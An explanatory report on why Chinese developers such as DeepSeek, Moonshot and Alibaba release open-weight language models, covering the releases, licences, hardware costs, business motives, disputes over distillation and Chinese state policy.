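# China's open-weight AI models: why they are released, how they spread, and what public weights mean for safety

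## What are open weights, and what have Chinese developers released?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change it. The best-known American systems, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are mostly closed. Customers send text to the company's computers and get an answer back, but they can't download the model. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights instead. In January 2025 the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released an open-weight model called R1. Since then DeepSeek, the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, and the start-ups Moonshot AI and Z.ai have published the weights of many of their strongest language models.

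Releasing a model's weights is close to irreversible. A company that runs a closed model can correct it, watch for abuse and shut out a customer, but a developer can do none of this to copies of the weights that other people hold. This loss of control appeals to users who want independence from a supplier and worries people who study dangerous uses of AI.

### What a download allows

A language model is a large calculation that takes in text and predicts what should follow. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers in that calculation until the predictions are good. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to billions or trillions of dials. Most of what the model has learned is stored in the weights, and a free, standard program can use them to run the model.

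People use a closed model through an app or an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's machines. Users choose the input and a few settings. The provider sees the requests, may filter them, and can change or retire the model at any time.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), a study of which models scientists pick for their research, lists what access to weights makes possible: archiving the model, testing it independently, running it locally or through a different provider, and adapting it to a specialized field. Archiving is valuable to scientists because they can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Businesses often want the weights for confidentiality, since a firm that runs the model on its own servers need not send its documents to anyone.

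Others can also alter a published model quickly. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and on 14 August the American chip company NVIDIA (2026) posted a version compressed to suit its own processors.

### Open weights and open source

The term "open source" comes from software, where it means that the public can read and change a program's code. For AI, the strict sense of the term covers the weights, the code, and enough about the training data for an outsider to study the model and rebuild it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief on China's open models, describes openness as a scale, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone may download under various licences. It adds that releases that include data and training code are uncommon.

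Kimi K3 is only partly open. Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and some of the infrastructure behind the training, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Many developers release less. But according to NVIDIA's documentation for the model, Moonshot has not disclosed how much training text it used or how it collected and labelled that text. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot about K3's design and change its behaviour, but they cannot check its training data or retrain it from scratch. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

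Chinese official language usually doesn't distinguish between open source and open weights. But *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published by the Communist Party newspaper's website, People's Daily Online, says that "open source" in AI refers primarily to open weights. Most Chinese statements about open-source AI make sense only if the term is read that way.

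### Adapting and serving a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, and therefore its behaviour, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. The result is a derivative model, such as Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, which the government-backed programme AI Singapore developed from Alibaba's Qwen for the languages of Southeast Asia. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide what customers may train for and keep the resulting weights.

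Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. It doesn't require the teacher's weights, so a developer can distil from a closed model through its API as well as from an open one. Chinese companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones. *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), published by Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open models, describes leading developers using models of 100 to 700 billion parameters as teachers for many smaller ones.

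Nearly all the large Chinese releases are mixture-of-experts models. Such a model divides much of its network into blocks called "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). K3 has 896 experts and selects 16 per token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. It uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, under 4 per cent, to process each token, so each answer takes far less computation than the model's total size would suggest. Meinhardt and colleagues connect the design's popularity in China with American export controls on advanced chips, which leave Chinese developers short of computing power. The French company Mistral had used the design earlier.

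Hosting means running a model on one's own computers and selling access to it. Only the developer and companies it approves can host a closed model, but any company can host an open-weight model, subject to the licence, so customers can choose a host by price, speed or country. Customers use the hosted model like any other API, and the host still sees what they send.

### Why a public model can be out of reach

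Anyone can download K3's weights for free, but a machine that can hold them is expensive.

A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make a byte. The memory that the weights need is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. For K3 at 4 bits per parameter:

2,800,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400,000,000,000 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter and 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits. A model with 4 billion parameters, 1/700 the size of K3, needs 2 gigabytes at 4 bits and 4 gigabytes at 8 bits, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

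The actual download is slightly larger than the calculated size. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, and the files take up 1.56 terabytes, as the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted on the day of release. The difference is probably because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of numbers, and developers tend to keep sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Processing text requires additional memory. The copy of the model card on Dell's site lists one compatible Dell machine, a server built around NVIDIA's B300 data-centre chips.

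The mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic for each token, but the machine still has to keep all 896 experts available because the next token may use different ones.

Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, is at the other end of the size range. As its name indicates, it has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Compressed to 4 bits each, the 35 billion take up 17.5 gigabytes. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, counts another 20.5 billion parameters in a component that stores information about short sequences of words, which would add about 10 gigabytes at the same compression. Even so, the compressed version runs on a single consumer graphics card, according to *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

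How people can use published weights therefore depends on the hardware they can afford. A hobbyist can own and alter the small Qwen model but can use K3 only by paying a host or renting servers by the hour. A university, cloud company or government can buy the hardware to run K3 and keep using it indefinitely.

### The releases, 2024 to 2026

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, many Chinese laboratories built their first systems on Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. Alibaba was already developing its Qwen models before DeepSeek became famous in 2025, and DeepSeek had published a large general-purpose model, V3, in December 2024.

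R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, followed in January 2025. It performed well enough at low enough cost to unsettle investors, and NVIDIA's shares suffered the largest one-day loss of value in American stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues add that users chose DeepSeek's models because the models were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, not because they were the best at everything.

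Alibaba released Qwen3 in the spring of 2025 in a range of sizes, the largest with 235 billion parameters. In June the search company Baidu, whose chief executive had argued loudly for closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly. Moonshot's Kimi K2 followed in July with a trillion parameters. By the end of the year, Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations publishing powerful models, from university laboratories to the largest internet companies. The smaller firms tended to focus on one flagship model, while Alibaba could afford to develop a whole family.

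Chinese developers' flagship models grew larger in 2026. DeepSeek's V4 series was in use by the summer, when Dunivin used V4-Flash to label text for the study of scientists' choices. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 by July, when Moonshot AI compared K3 with it, and GLM-5.3 by September. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Moonshot reported 67.5 per cent for K3, 46.2 for GLM-5.2 and 70.0 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. Developers' published scores for their own models call for some caution, but K3's score on the test's official leaderboard is almost the same, at 67.3.

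Moonshot opened K3 to its customers in mid-July and posted the weights eleven days later. In the same month, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, and promised to publish its weights soon. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in the same two steps, first to customers on 23 October and then as public weights on 4 November. K3.1 Pro is the K3 model after a much larger second stage of training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and it has the same number of parameters. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Huawei had announced support for running the model on its AI chips.

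In early December, the start-up MiniMax unveiled M4, a model almost as large as K3, and said it planned to publish the weights, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. At about the same time, Alibaba released the small Qwen4 model described above. It had kept its flagship, Qwen4-Max, available only through its API.

The table covers the releases that best show how size and terms have changed.

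| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters: total (active) | Licence | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | DeepSeek's own, with restrictions | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT | Yes |
| Qwen3, largest version | Alibaba | April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
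| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Modified MIT | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Kimi K3 License | Yes, from 27 July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Moonshot's own, close to K3's | Yes, from 4 November |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | November 2026 | Largest of the Qwen4 family | None; API only | No |
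| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion (66 billion) | To come with the weights | Planned |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | December 2026 | 35 billion (about 3 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Yes |

### What the licences permit

The right to use a model commercially comes from its licence, not from the publication of its weights. Chinese developers first made their licences more permissive, then partly reversed that change for some large models.

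Licence restrictions were common in 2024. Alibaba licensed the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for research only, and DeepSeek limited the redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. A year later both companies were using standard software licences. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which is about as permissive but also grants patent rights and requires people who pass on altered files to mark the changes. Hugging Face found that Apache 2.0 became close to the default for Chinese open models after R1. Company lawyers already know both licences, which removes one obstacle to adoption.

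Moonshot released K2 under the MIT License with an added condition that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, raised the clause on the licence-discussion mailing list of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. "Badgeware" is an older nickname for software that requires its users to display the maker's branding.

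For K3, Moonshot AI wrote a longer license and dropped the MIT name. The license grants broad permission, free of charge, to run, copy, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model, subject to two commercial conditions.

The heavier one concerns "Model as a Service", which the licence defines as giving third parties access to the model in a way that lets them meaningfully control the inputs, the parameters or the training data. If a company or any of its affiliates is in that business, and the group's total revenue from all sources exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before making commercial use of K3 or a model derived from it. The blog Interconnected called this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. In practice, the most important commercial hosts have to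 negotiate with Moonshot. Model as a Service does not include finished products that merely contain the model or services that only pass requests on to another host.

The second condition is K2's display rule with the name changed and the same two thresholds. Neither condition applies to internal use, or to anyone who reaches K3 through Moonshot's official products or its certified partners. A hospital group of any income can therefore run K3 for its own staff without meeting either condition. A start-up with 5 million dollars in revenue may host the model for paying customers without asking Moonshot, but a cloud company with 25 million must ask first. The licence for K3.1 Pro keeps both conditions, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

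These terms concern money and attribution. The K3 licence has no list of forbidden uses, only a general duty to obey applicable laws, so it adds little protection against misuse.

MiniMax may have gone further than Moonshot in restricting use. According to BestHub, a developer site and a weaker source than a licence text, the licence of MiniMax's M2.7 model allows free use only for non-commercial purposes and requires written permission for everything else. Alibaba's December release shows that the older pattern of permissive licensing survives, at least for small models. Under Apache 2.0, a company of any size can host and sell Qwen4-35B-A3B without displaying Alibaba's name to users.

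## Why do Chinese companies give their models away?

Alibaba collects no licence fees for its newest small model, although training models is expensive. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites an estimate of around $200 million to train a leading open-weight model in 2026.

The Chinese state encourages open release, but the companies also have commercial reasons for it. These vary by company, so a reason that applies to Moonshot may not apply to Alibaba.

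### Too few chips to serve everyone

Since 2022, US export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips. A developer needs chips to train a model and more chips to answer customers' requests (inference). Training occupies a fixed number of chips for weeks or months, while inference needs more chips as the number of users grows. A company can therefore have enough chips to train an excellent model but too few to serve it to many customers. If it publishes the weights, hosting companies elsewhere can serve the customers it would have turned away.

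Moonshot fits this explanation best. Three days after it unveiled K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that Chinese laboratories talk about the shortage "all the time", and that publishing weights puts other companies' computers to work for the developer. Z.ai also acknowledged, when it reported its half-year results in August 2026, that scarce computing power limited its growth and hurt its service at busy times, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*.

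Kotasthane and colleagues think the chip shortage is at most a secondary motive. If it were the main motive, they argue, companies short of chips would release their models and companies with plenty would keep theirs closed. But Alibaba has the largest cloud business in China and releases more than anyone else, while several smaller start-ups began with closed models. Meta released Llama although it had one of the world's largest stocks of chips and faced no export controls. Kotasthane and colleagues also cite reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers and note that older chips can handle ordinary inference.

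The comparison with Alibaba shows that a company can favour open release without a shortage of computing power, but the shortage may still have been important to Moonshot. Idle machines in a Chinese data centre are also of limited use to Moonshot if they can't hold a model as large as K3. Chan's more modest claim, that limited computing power makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain the choice, fits the evidence better.

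### Recognition, recruits and investors

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, has argued both sides. In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, he told an interviewer that a company with a leading model would probably be irrational to release its weights. Laggards might do so, he said, "to stir things up". Sixteen months later, Moonshot released the weights of K2. In August 2025 the interviewer asked whether the release reflected belief or market tactics, and Yang said it was a mixture. He said publishing the weights helped Moonshot find customers, though it did not improve the underlying model. He gave the example of a start-up that trains a specialised legal assistant on top of K2 and adds its own tools.

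A free download gives people a reason to try an unknown company's product. An American firm can test one of Moonshot's Kimi models on American servers without signing a contract or sending documents to Beijing. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) lists some early American users. The programming start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler work, and Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate some of the training data for its own first model. Such uses may not earn Moonshot any money, but they are good advertising for its models.

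Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, gave a less commercial account in a 2024 interview. He said that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage because others catch up, and that open source is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and earns a company respect. He also said that DeepSeek was not out for a quick profit, and its low revenue in 2025 is consistent with this. DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to figures from The Information cited in 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026). That means it took in around 7 million dollars in 2025, the year R1 made it famous.

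Respect should help a laboratory recruit, since researchers like other people to read and use their work, but the evidence for this is thin. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has more followers than any other organisation on Hugging Face, and that Chinese companies wrote most of the site's most popular papers. Neither fact shows that respect for a laboratory led anyone to take a job there.

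The evidence about investors is better. 晚点LatePost put Moonshot's value at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025, over $20 billion in May 2026 and $35 billion after the release of K3. By November Moonshot had closed a private funding round at about $50 billion. Z.ai and MiniMax each published their strongest open model at the end of 2025, then listed their shares in Hong Kong in January. But investors also looked at test scores and sales, and an equally good closed model might have raised as much. Investors' enthusiasm also may not last. Z.ai's shares rose from an issue price of HK$116.20 to HK$2,980 in June, then lost more than 85 per cent of their peak value by late November, according to The Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). MiniMax's shares fell below their issue price.

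Companies that already have an audience need this kind of attention less. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. ByteDance has released selected models and datasets, but Hugging Face describes it as competing mainly through its apps.

### Alibaba's cloud business

Alibaba can make money from a free model because it also rents out computers. A company that adapts Qwen needs computers to fine-tune the model and then to serve its own customers, and Alibaba would like to supply both. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open source "will drive demand for AI", and with it demand for training and inference. In early 2026 he contrasted companies like Alibaba and Google, which sell everything from computing to applications, with firms that only develop models and so struggle to earn anything from open source.

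Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 per cent year on year in the quarter to September 2025, and its AI-related cloud revenue at least doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues credit a significant part of this growth to developers who build on Qwen. That is plausible, but Alibaba's revenue figures don't separate those developers from its other customers, and someone who downloads Qwen can just as easily run it on machines rented from Amazon.

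Baidu has a similar mix of businesses. While releasing Ernie 4.5 as an open model, it was also investing in its own AI chips and in PaddlePaddle, its software for building AI systems. Open models can bring developers to both.

Competition within China probably pushed these companies to release models faster. Tsai recalled that after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Alibaba's AI team cancelled their holidays and slept in the office until they had released a competitive model.

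### Pressure on American prices

A free model limits what a rival can charge for one that is only slightly better. In July 2026, Fortune compared prices per million output tokens: $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable, $15 for K3, $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Published weights push prices down further because other hosts can undercut the developer, as far as the licence allows.

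Kotasthane and colleagues see this as a familiar strategy in technology, in which a company makes its competitor's main product so cheap that the competitor can't earn much from it. They argue that lower income would eventually leave American laboratories with less to spend on research.

This may describe the effect better than the motive. Yang's remark about stirring things up is the closest a founder comes to admitting such a motive, but he was describing what other companies might do. A start-up that releases a model bears the whole cost, while every competitor of Anthropic and OpenAI shares the benefit. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, gives a more practical reason for sharing. He says Chinese companies can't win with closed models, so they behave like a study group in which each builds on what the others publish.

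The American companies have held up well so far. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and Kotasthane and colleagues accept that American laboratories can still charge high prices. Chinese developers are also under pressure. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot have been cutting prices.

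### What a release has to earn back

A simple example shows what a developer gives up and how it might recover the money. The numbers are invented.

A laboratory has enough chips to serve 1 trillion tokens a day, at a cost of $0.60 per million. While it is the only seller, it charges $1.50 per million. A trillion is a million millions, so its daily profit before research costs is:

(1.50 − 0.60) × 1,000,000 = $900,000

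The laboratory then publishes the weights. Other hosts start selling the same model, and competition pushes the price down to $0.90:

(0.90 − 0.60) × 1,000,000 = $300,000

The release now has to bring in $600,000 a day, or about $219 million a year, from other sources. A company with a cloud business could earn this from an extra $3 million a day in cloud sales, if it keeps 20 cents of each dollar as profit. A start-up without one has to get the money from licence fees, new customers for its other products or, for a time, investors.

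The laboratory loses less from the release if it cannot meet demand on its own. Suppose customers want 3 trillion tokens a day and the laboratory can serve only 1 trillion. Other hosts can then sell 2 trillion without taking any of its customers. If those hosts are also short of chips, the price may stay at $1.50, in which case the release costs the laboratory nothing.

Licence fees can then make the release a net gain. Moonshot has been in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about taking 30 per cent of their revenue from K3, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026). The table applies the same percentage to other hosts' sales of 2 trillion tokens.

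| Invented case | Price per million tokens | Daily profit on own sales | Daily licence fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | $1.50 | $900,000 | None | $900,000 |
| Open, no fees, price falls | $0.90 | $300,000 | None | $300,000 |
| Open, 30% fee, price falls | $0.90 | $300,000 | $540,000 | $840,000 |
| Open, 30% fee, price holds | $1.50 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $1,800,000 |

The fee also keeps the price from falling much further. A host that has the same costs as the laboratory but pays 30 per cent of its revenue in fees loses money at any price below about $0.86.

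The example makes open release look better than it should, because a closed laboratory with three times as many orders as it can fill could raise its price. At $2.00 it would earn $1.4 million a day, and only the last row of the table shows higher earnings. The financial case for open release is weaker still for a laboratory with idle chips, because other hosts take customers that it could have served itself.

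Moonshot has a popular model, too few chips and no cloud business of its own, which helps explain why its licence for K3 calls for separate agreements with large hosts. In November its head of international business said that Moonshot was working with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the cloud company Nebius, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*. Z.ai is also considering revenue-sharing deals with foreign cloud providers.

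### Do the companies make money?

Z.ai and MiniMax publish financial accounts because their shares trade in Hong Kong. Moonshot is private and has filed confidentially for a listing, so its sales figures come from people who have spoken to reporters.

| Company | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Adjusted net loss, first half of 2026 | Annualised revenue, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 954 million yuan ($142 million) | 1.96 billion yuan (about $290 million) | $1.6 billion |
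| MiniMax | $116.6 million | More than double the year before | About $800 million |
| Moonshot | Not public | Not public | Over $1 billion |

Z.ai's figure in the last column is its August revenue multiplied by twelve, as 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) explains. That puts its August revenue at about $130 million, nearly as much as in the whole first half of the year. The companies call their figures "ARR", which can mean either subscription income that recurs each year or all recent income scaled up to a year. 晚点LatePost notes that Z.ai and MiniMax have not made clear which they mean. Moonshot's figure was $300 million as recently as June, and NDTV Profit reported an internal forecast of $2 billion by the end of 2026.

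Z.ai's accounts give the most detailed view of the business. Its API and related platform services brought in 86.5 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The API's margin after direct costs, but before research, was 24.6 per cent, up from a slight loss a year earlier. That is still thin compared with the 33 per cent margin of the invented laboratory above, even after its price has fallen.

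That margin does not come close to paying for research. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development, more than twice its revenue. Its gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan from the year before, while its research spending rose by about 540 million. Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026) reports that revenue was also around 30 per cent below analysts' forecasts, and that price competition and limited access to advanced chips cast doubt on profits. J.P. Morgan's analysts expect an adjusted profit by 2028.

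Z.ai's older business, installing models on customers' own machines, shrank by 20.5 per cent. Open weights may have contributed, since customers can now install the models themselves, but Z.ai has also been deliberately shifting towards its API.

So Z.ai can sell access to an open-weight model for more than it costs to serve, but investors still pay for the research. That alone doesn't count against open release, because closed developers have run large losses too. Anthropic is closer to profitability, with an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 and an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's soaring sales, steep losses, US$600b computing deals* (2026). But Anthropic is far larger and sells more capable models at higher prices, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of keeping weights private.

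### How much do they owe to distillation?

A company can more easily give a model away if it cost little to make. American companies and officials say that Chinese developers save money by distilling American models, which means training on their answers. Distillation is a common technique, and Anthropic calls it legitimate when a company trains on its own models' answers. The complaint is that developers get the answers through false accounts, in violation of the terms of service.

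OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and Microsoft's security team reportedly detected accounts linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Decoder gives Anthropic's breakdown as more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and only 150,000 for DeepSeek.

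The dispute grew after the release of K3. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (Reuters, *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). He did not publish the information. A day later, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who objected to the lack of evidence. Some of them pointed to K3's technical innovations.

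Anthropic published more detail in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. ThePrint reported that Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges over the same months, from more than 3,500 accounts, to Alibaba.

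In the report, Anthropic also made a new kind of allegation, that Moonshot had secretly forwarded questions from its customers to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept the answers for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days. Most went to Claude Opus, not the model Kratsios had named.

Moonshot declined to comment on the report, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry says accusations of industrial-scale distillation have "no factual or legal basis". In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry also argues that distillation is common practice in both countries.

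Anthropic's counts come from its own records, which outsiders can't check, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The independent evidence is indirect. Kotasthane and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's finding that K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude. They also cite a study of how models use software tools, in which Kimi K2 resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely than some of Anthropic's own models resemble each other. Both findings suggest that Claude's answers were in the training data, but those answers could have come from the public internet, where many people post them.

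The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness at hacking may be another sign of distillation from Claude. In tests by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, K3 scored 32.2 per cent on exploiting software flaws, against 76.2 per cent for leading American models with their outer safeguards switched off. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of this kind, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples and be weak in this area. The low score is also consistent with a company that concentrated on programming and office work and never trained its model for hacking.

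None of this evidence measures how much money distillation saved, but a rough calculation suggests that distillation can't replace most of the training. If each of Moonshot's 23 million alleged exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (a guess), they would total 46 billion tokens. Developers now train large models on more than 10 trillion, so even exchanges ten times as long would supply only a small part of the training text.

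The saving is more likely to come late in training, when developers teach a model to reason through problems and use tools. A fairly small number of good examples can make a large difference at that stage. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories targeted reasoning, programming and tool use. Copying worked examples from a stronger model could save a developer months of experiments, but nobody outside the companies knows how many.

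Other causes of low costs are easier to confirm. Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the computing needed for each token, and Chinese developers reuse one another's published models and methods. Some well-known figures also omit much of the cost. DeepSeek reported that R1 cost $294,000 to train, but this covers only the extra training that turned its existing V3 model into R1. Z.ai spent over $300 million on research in six months, which is a better guide to the cost of continuing to produce such models, even if the company had help from Claude.

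## How far is open release a strategy of the Chinese state?

China's government has encouraged "open source" in AI since 2017, well before Chinese companies had large language models to release. It also subsidises some of the chips and computing behind those models. But the companies had their own reasons for publishing weights, and some kept their models closed despite the official encouragement. The government seems to have made open models part of its strategy only after they had succeeded.

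### What officials have meant by "open source"

The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI in July 2017. One of its four basic principles is "Open-Source and Open", as translated by DigiChina, a Stanford University project (*China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'*, 2017). The drafters wanted companies, universities and research institutes to innovate together and share the results, including between military and civilian projects. They also planned open-source platforms for AI software and hardware. The drafters can't have had today's language models in mind, because the Google paper that led to them had only just come out (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

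"Open" could also mean open to partners. In its guidance on "open innovation platforms", the science ministry encouraged the organisations running them to bring in universities and research institutes, according to CSET's *Ministry of Science and Technology Notice on the Publication of the Guidance*.

For the next few years, official encouragement concentrated on ordinary software. In March 2021, China's parliament passed a five-year plan for the period to 2025. It covered areas from trade to defence and encouraged companies to open their source code and hardware designs (translated in CSET's *China 14th Five-Year Plan*). The industry ministry's software plan for the same period called for more home-grown open-source software, according to TechRadar's *China set to embrace open source in new software push*.

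By 2025 officials were talking about AI models too. That July, China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for international open-source communities. A month later the State Council published its guidelines for "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy and public services. The guidelines support communities where developers share models, tools and datasets, and encourage universities to give students credit for open-source work.

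China's current five-year plan dates from March 2026 and runs to 2030. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the planners promise to "strengthen the open-source ecosystem" and, in the part on international cooperation, to develop open-source technology for the whole world. These passages don't mention weights and would cover ordinary software too. The planners also want stronger systems for registering algorithms and assessing their security. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, found the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese companies were doing with open models.

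Xi Jinping gave his most detailed public speech on AI on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He mentioned open source once, saying that the world should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). "Open source" here means open weights, though Webster thinks the term keeps some of its older, broader meaning. Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry, said more specifically that China would provide the world with high-performance open-source models, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

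Quartz (2026) reported that Xi had presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, was more cautious. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* points out that Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contained a very similar line, and that "openness" in Chinese speeches often refers to trade and investment. Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement of open models, since they are China's biggest selling point abroad.

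Webster notes that Xi then said AI must be "secure and controllable". He connects this to Xi's 2014 principle that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. China's rules on generative AI also give development and security equal weight. Officials can therefore quote the same speech to argue for either restricting or promoting open models.

### What the state hopes to gain

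The aim that officials state most plainly is faster adoption of AI at home. In the current five-year plan, they want AI in factories, farms, clinics, schools and government offices, and cheaper computing for small and medium-sized companies. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet*, writes that the leadership intends AI to be the main driver of productivity, but warns that success is not guaranteed.

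Free models should help, because a company can adapt one to its own work without paying for access. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress, describes two loops in a March 2026 report that Kotasthane and colleagues cite. In the first, developers improve on one another's open models. In the second, factories, warehouses and robots use the models and generate data that developers use to build better ones. The commission calls this "a coherent doctrine" and rejects the view that China is merely coping with chip controls.

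The planners want industrial datasets and wide industrial use, so the second loop fits their stated aims. But open weights don't automatically create that loop. A factory that runs a downloaded model on its own servers keeps its data unless it agrees to share them. A developer that served the same factory through an API could collect the data more easily.

Officials also want Chinese models to run on Chinese chips. The five-year plan aims for an "independent, controllable, and coordinated hardware–software ecosystem", with model developers, chipmakers and cloud providers working more closely together. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) records that Xi stressed self-reliance and better domestic chips and software at an April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Chinese leaders have since pressed AI laboratories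 to use domestic hardware, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026).

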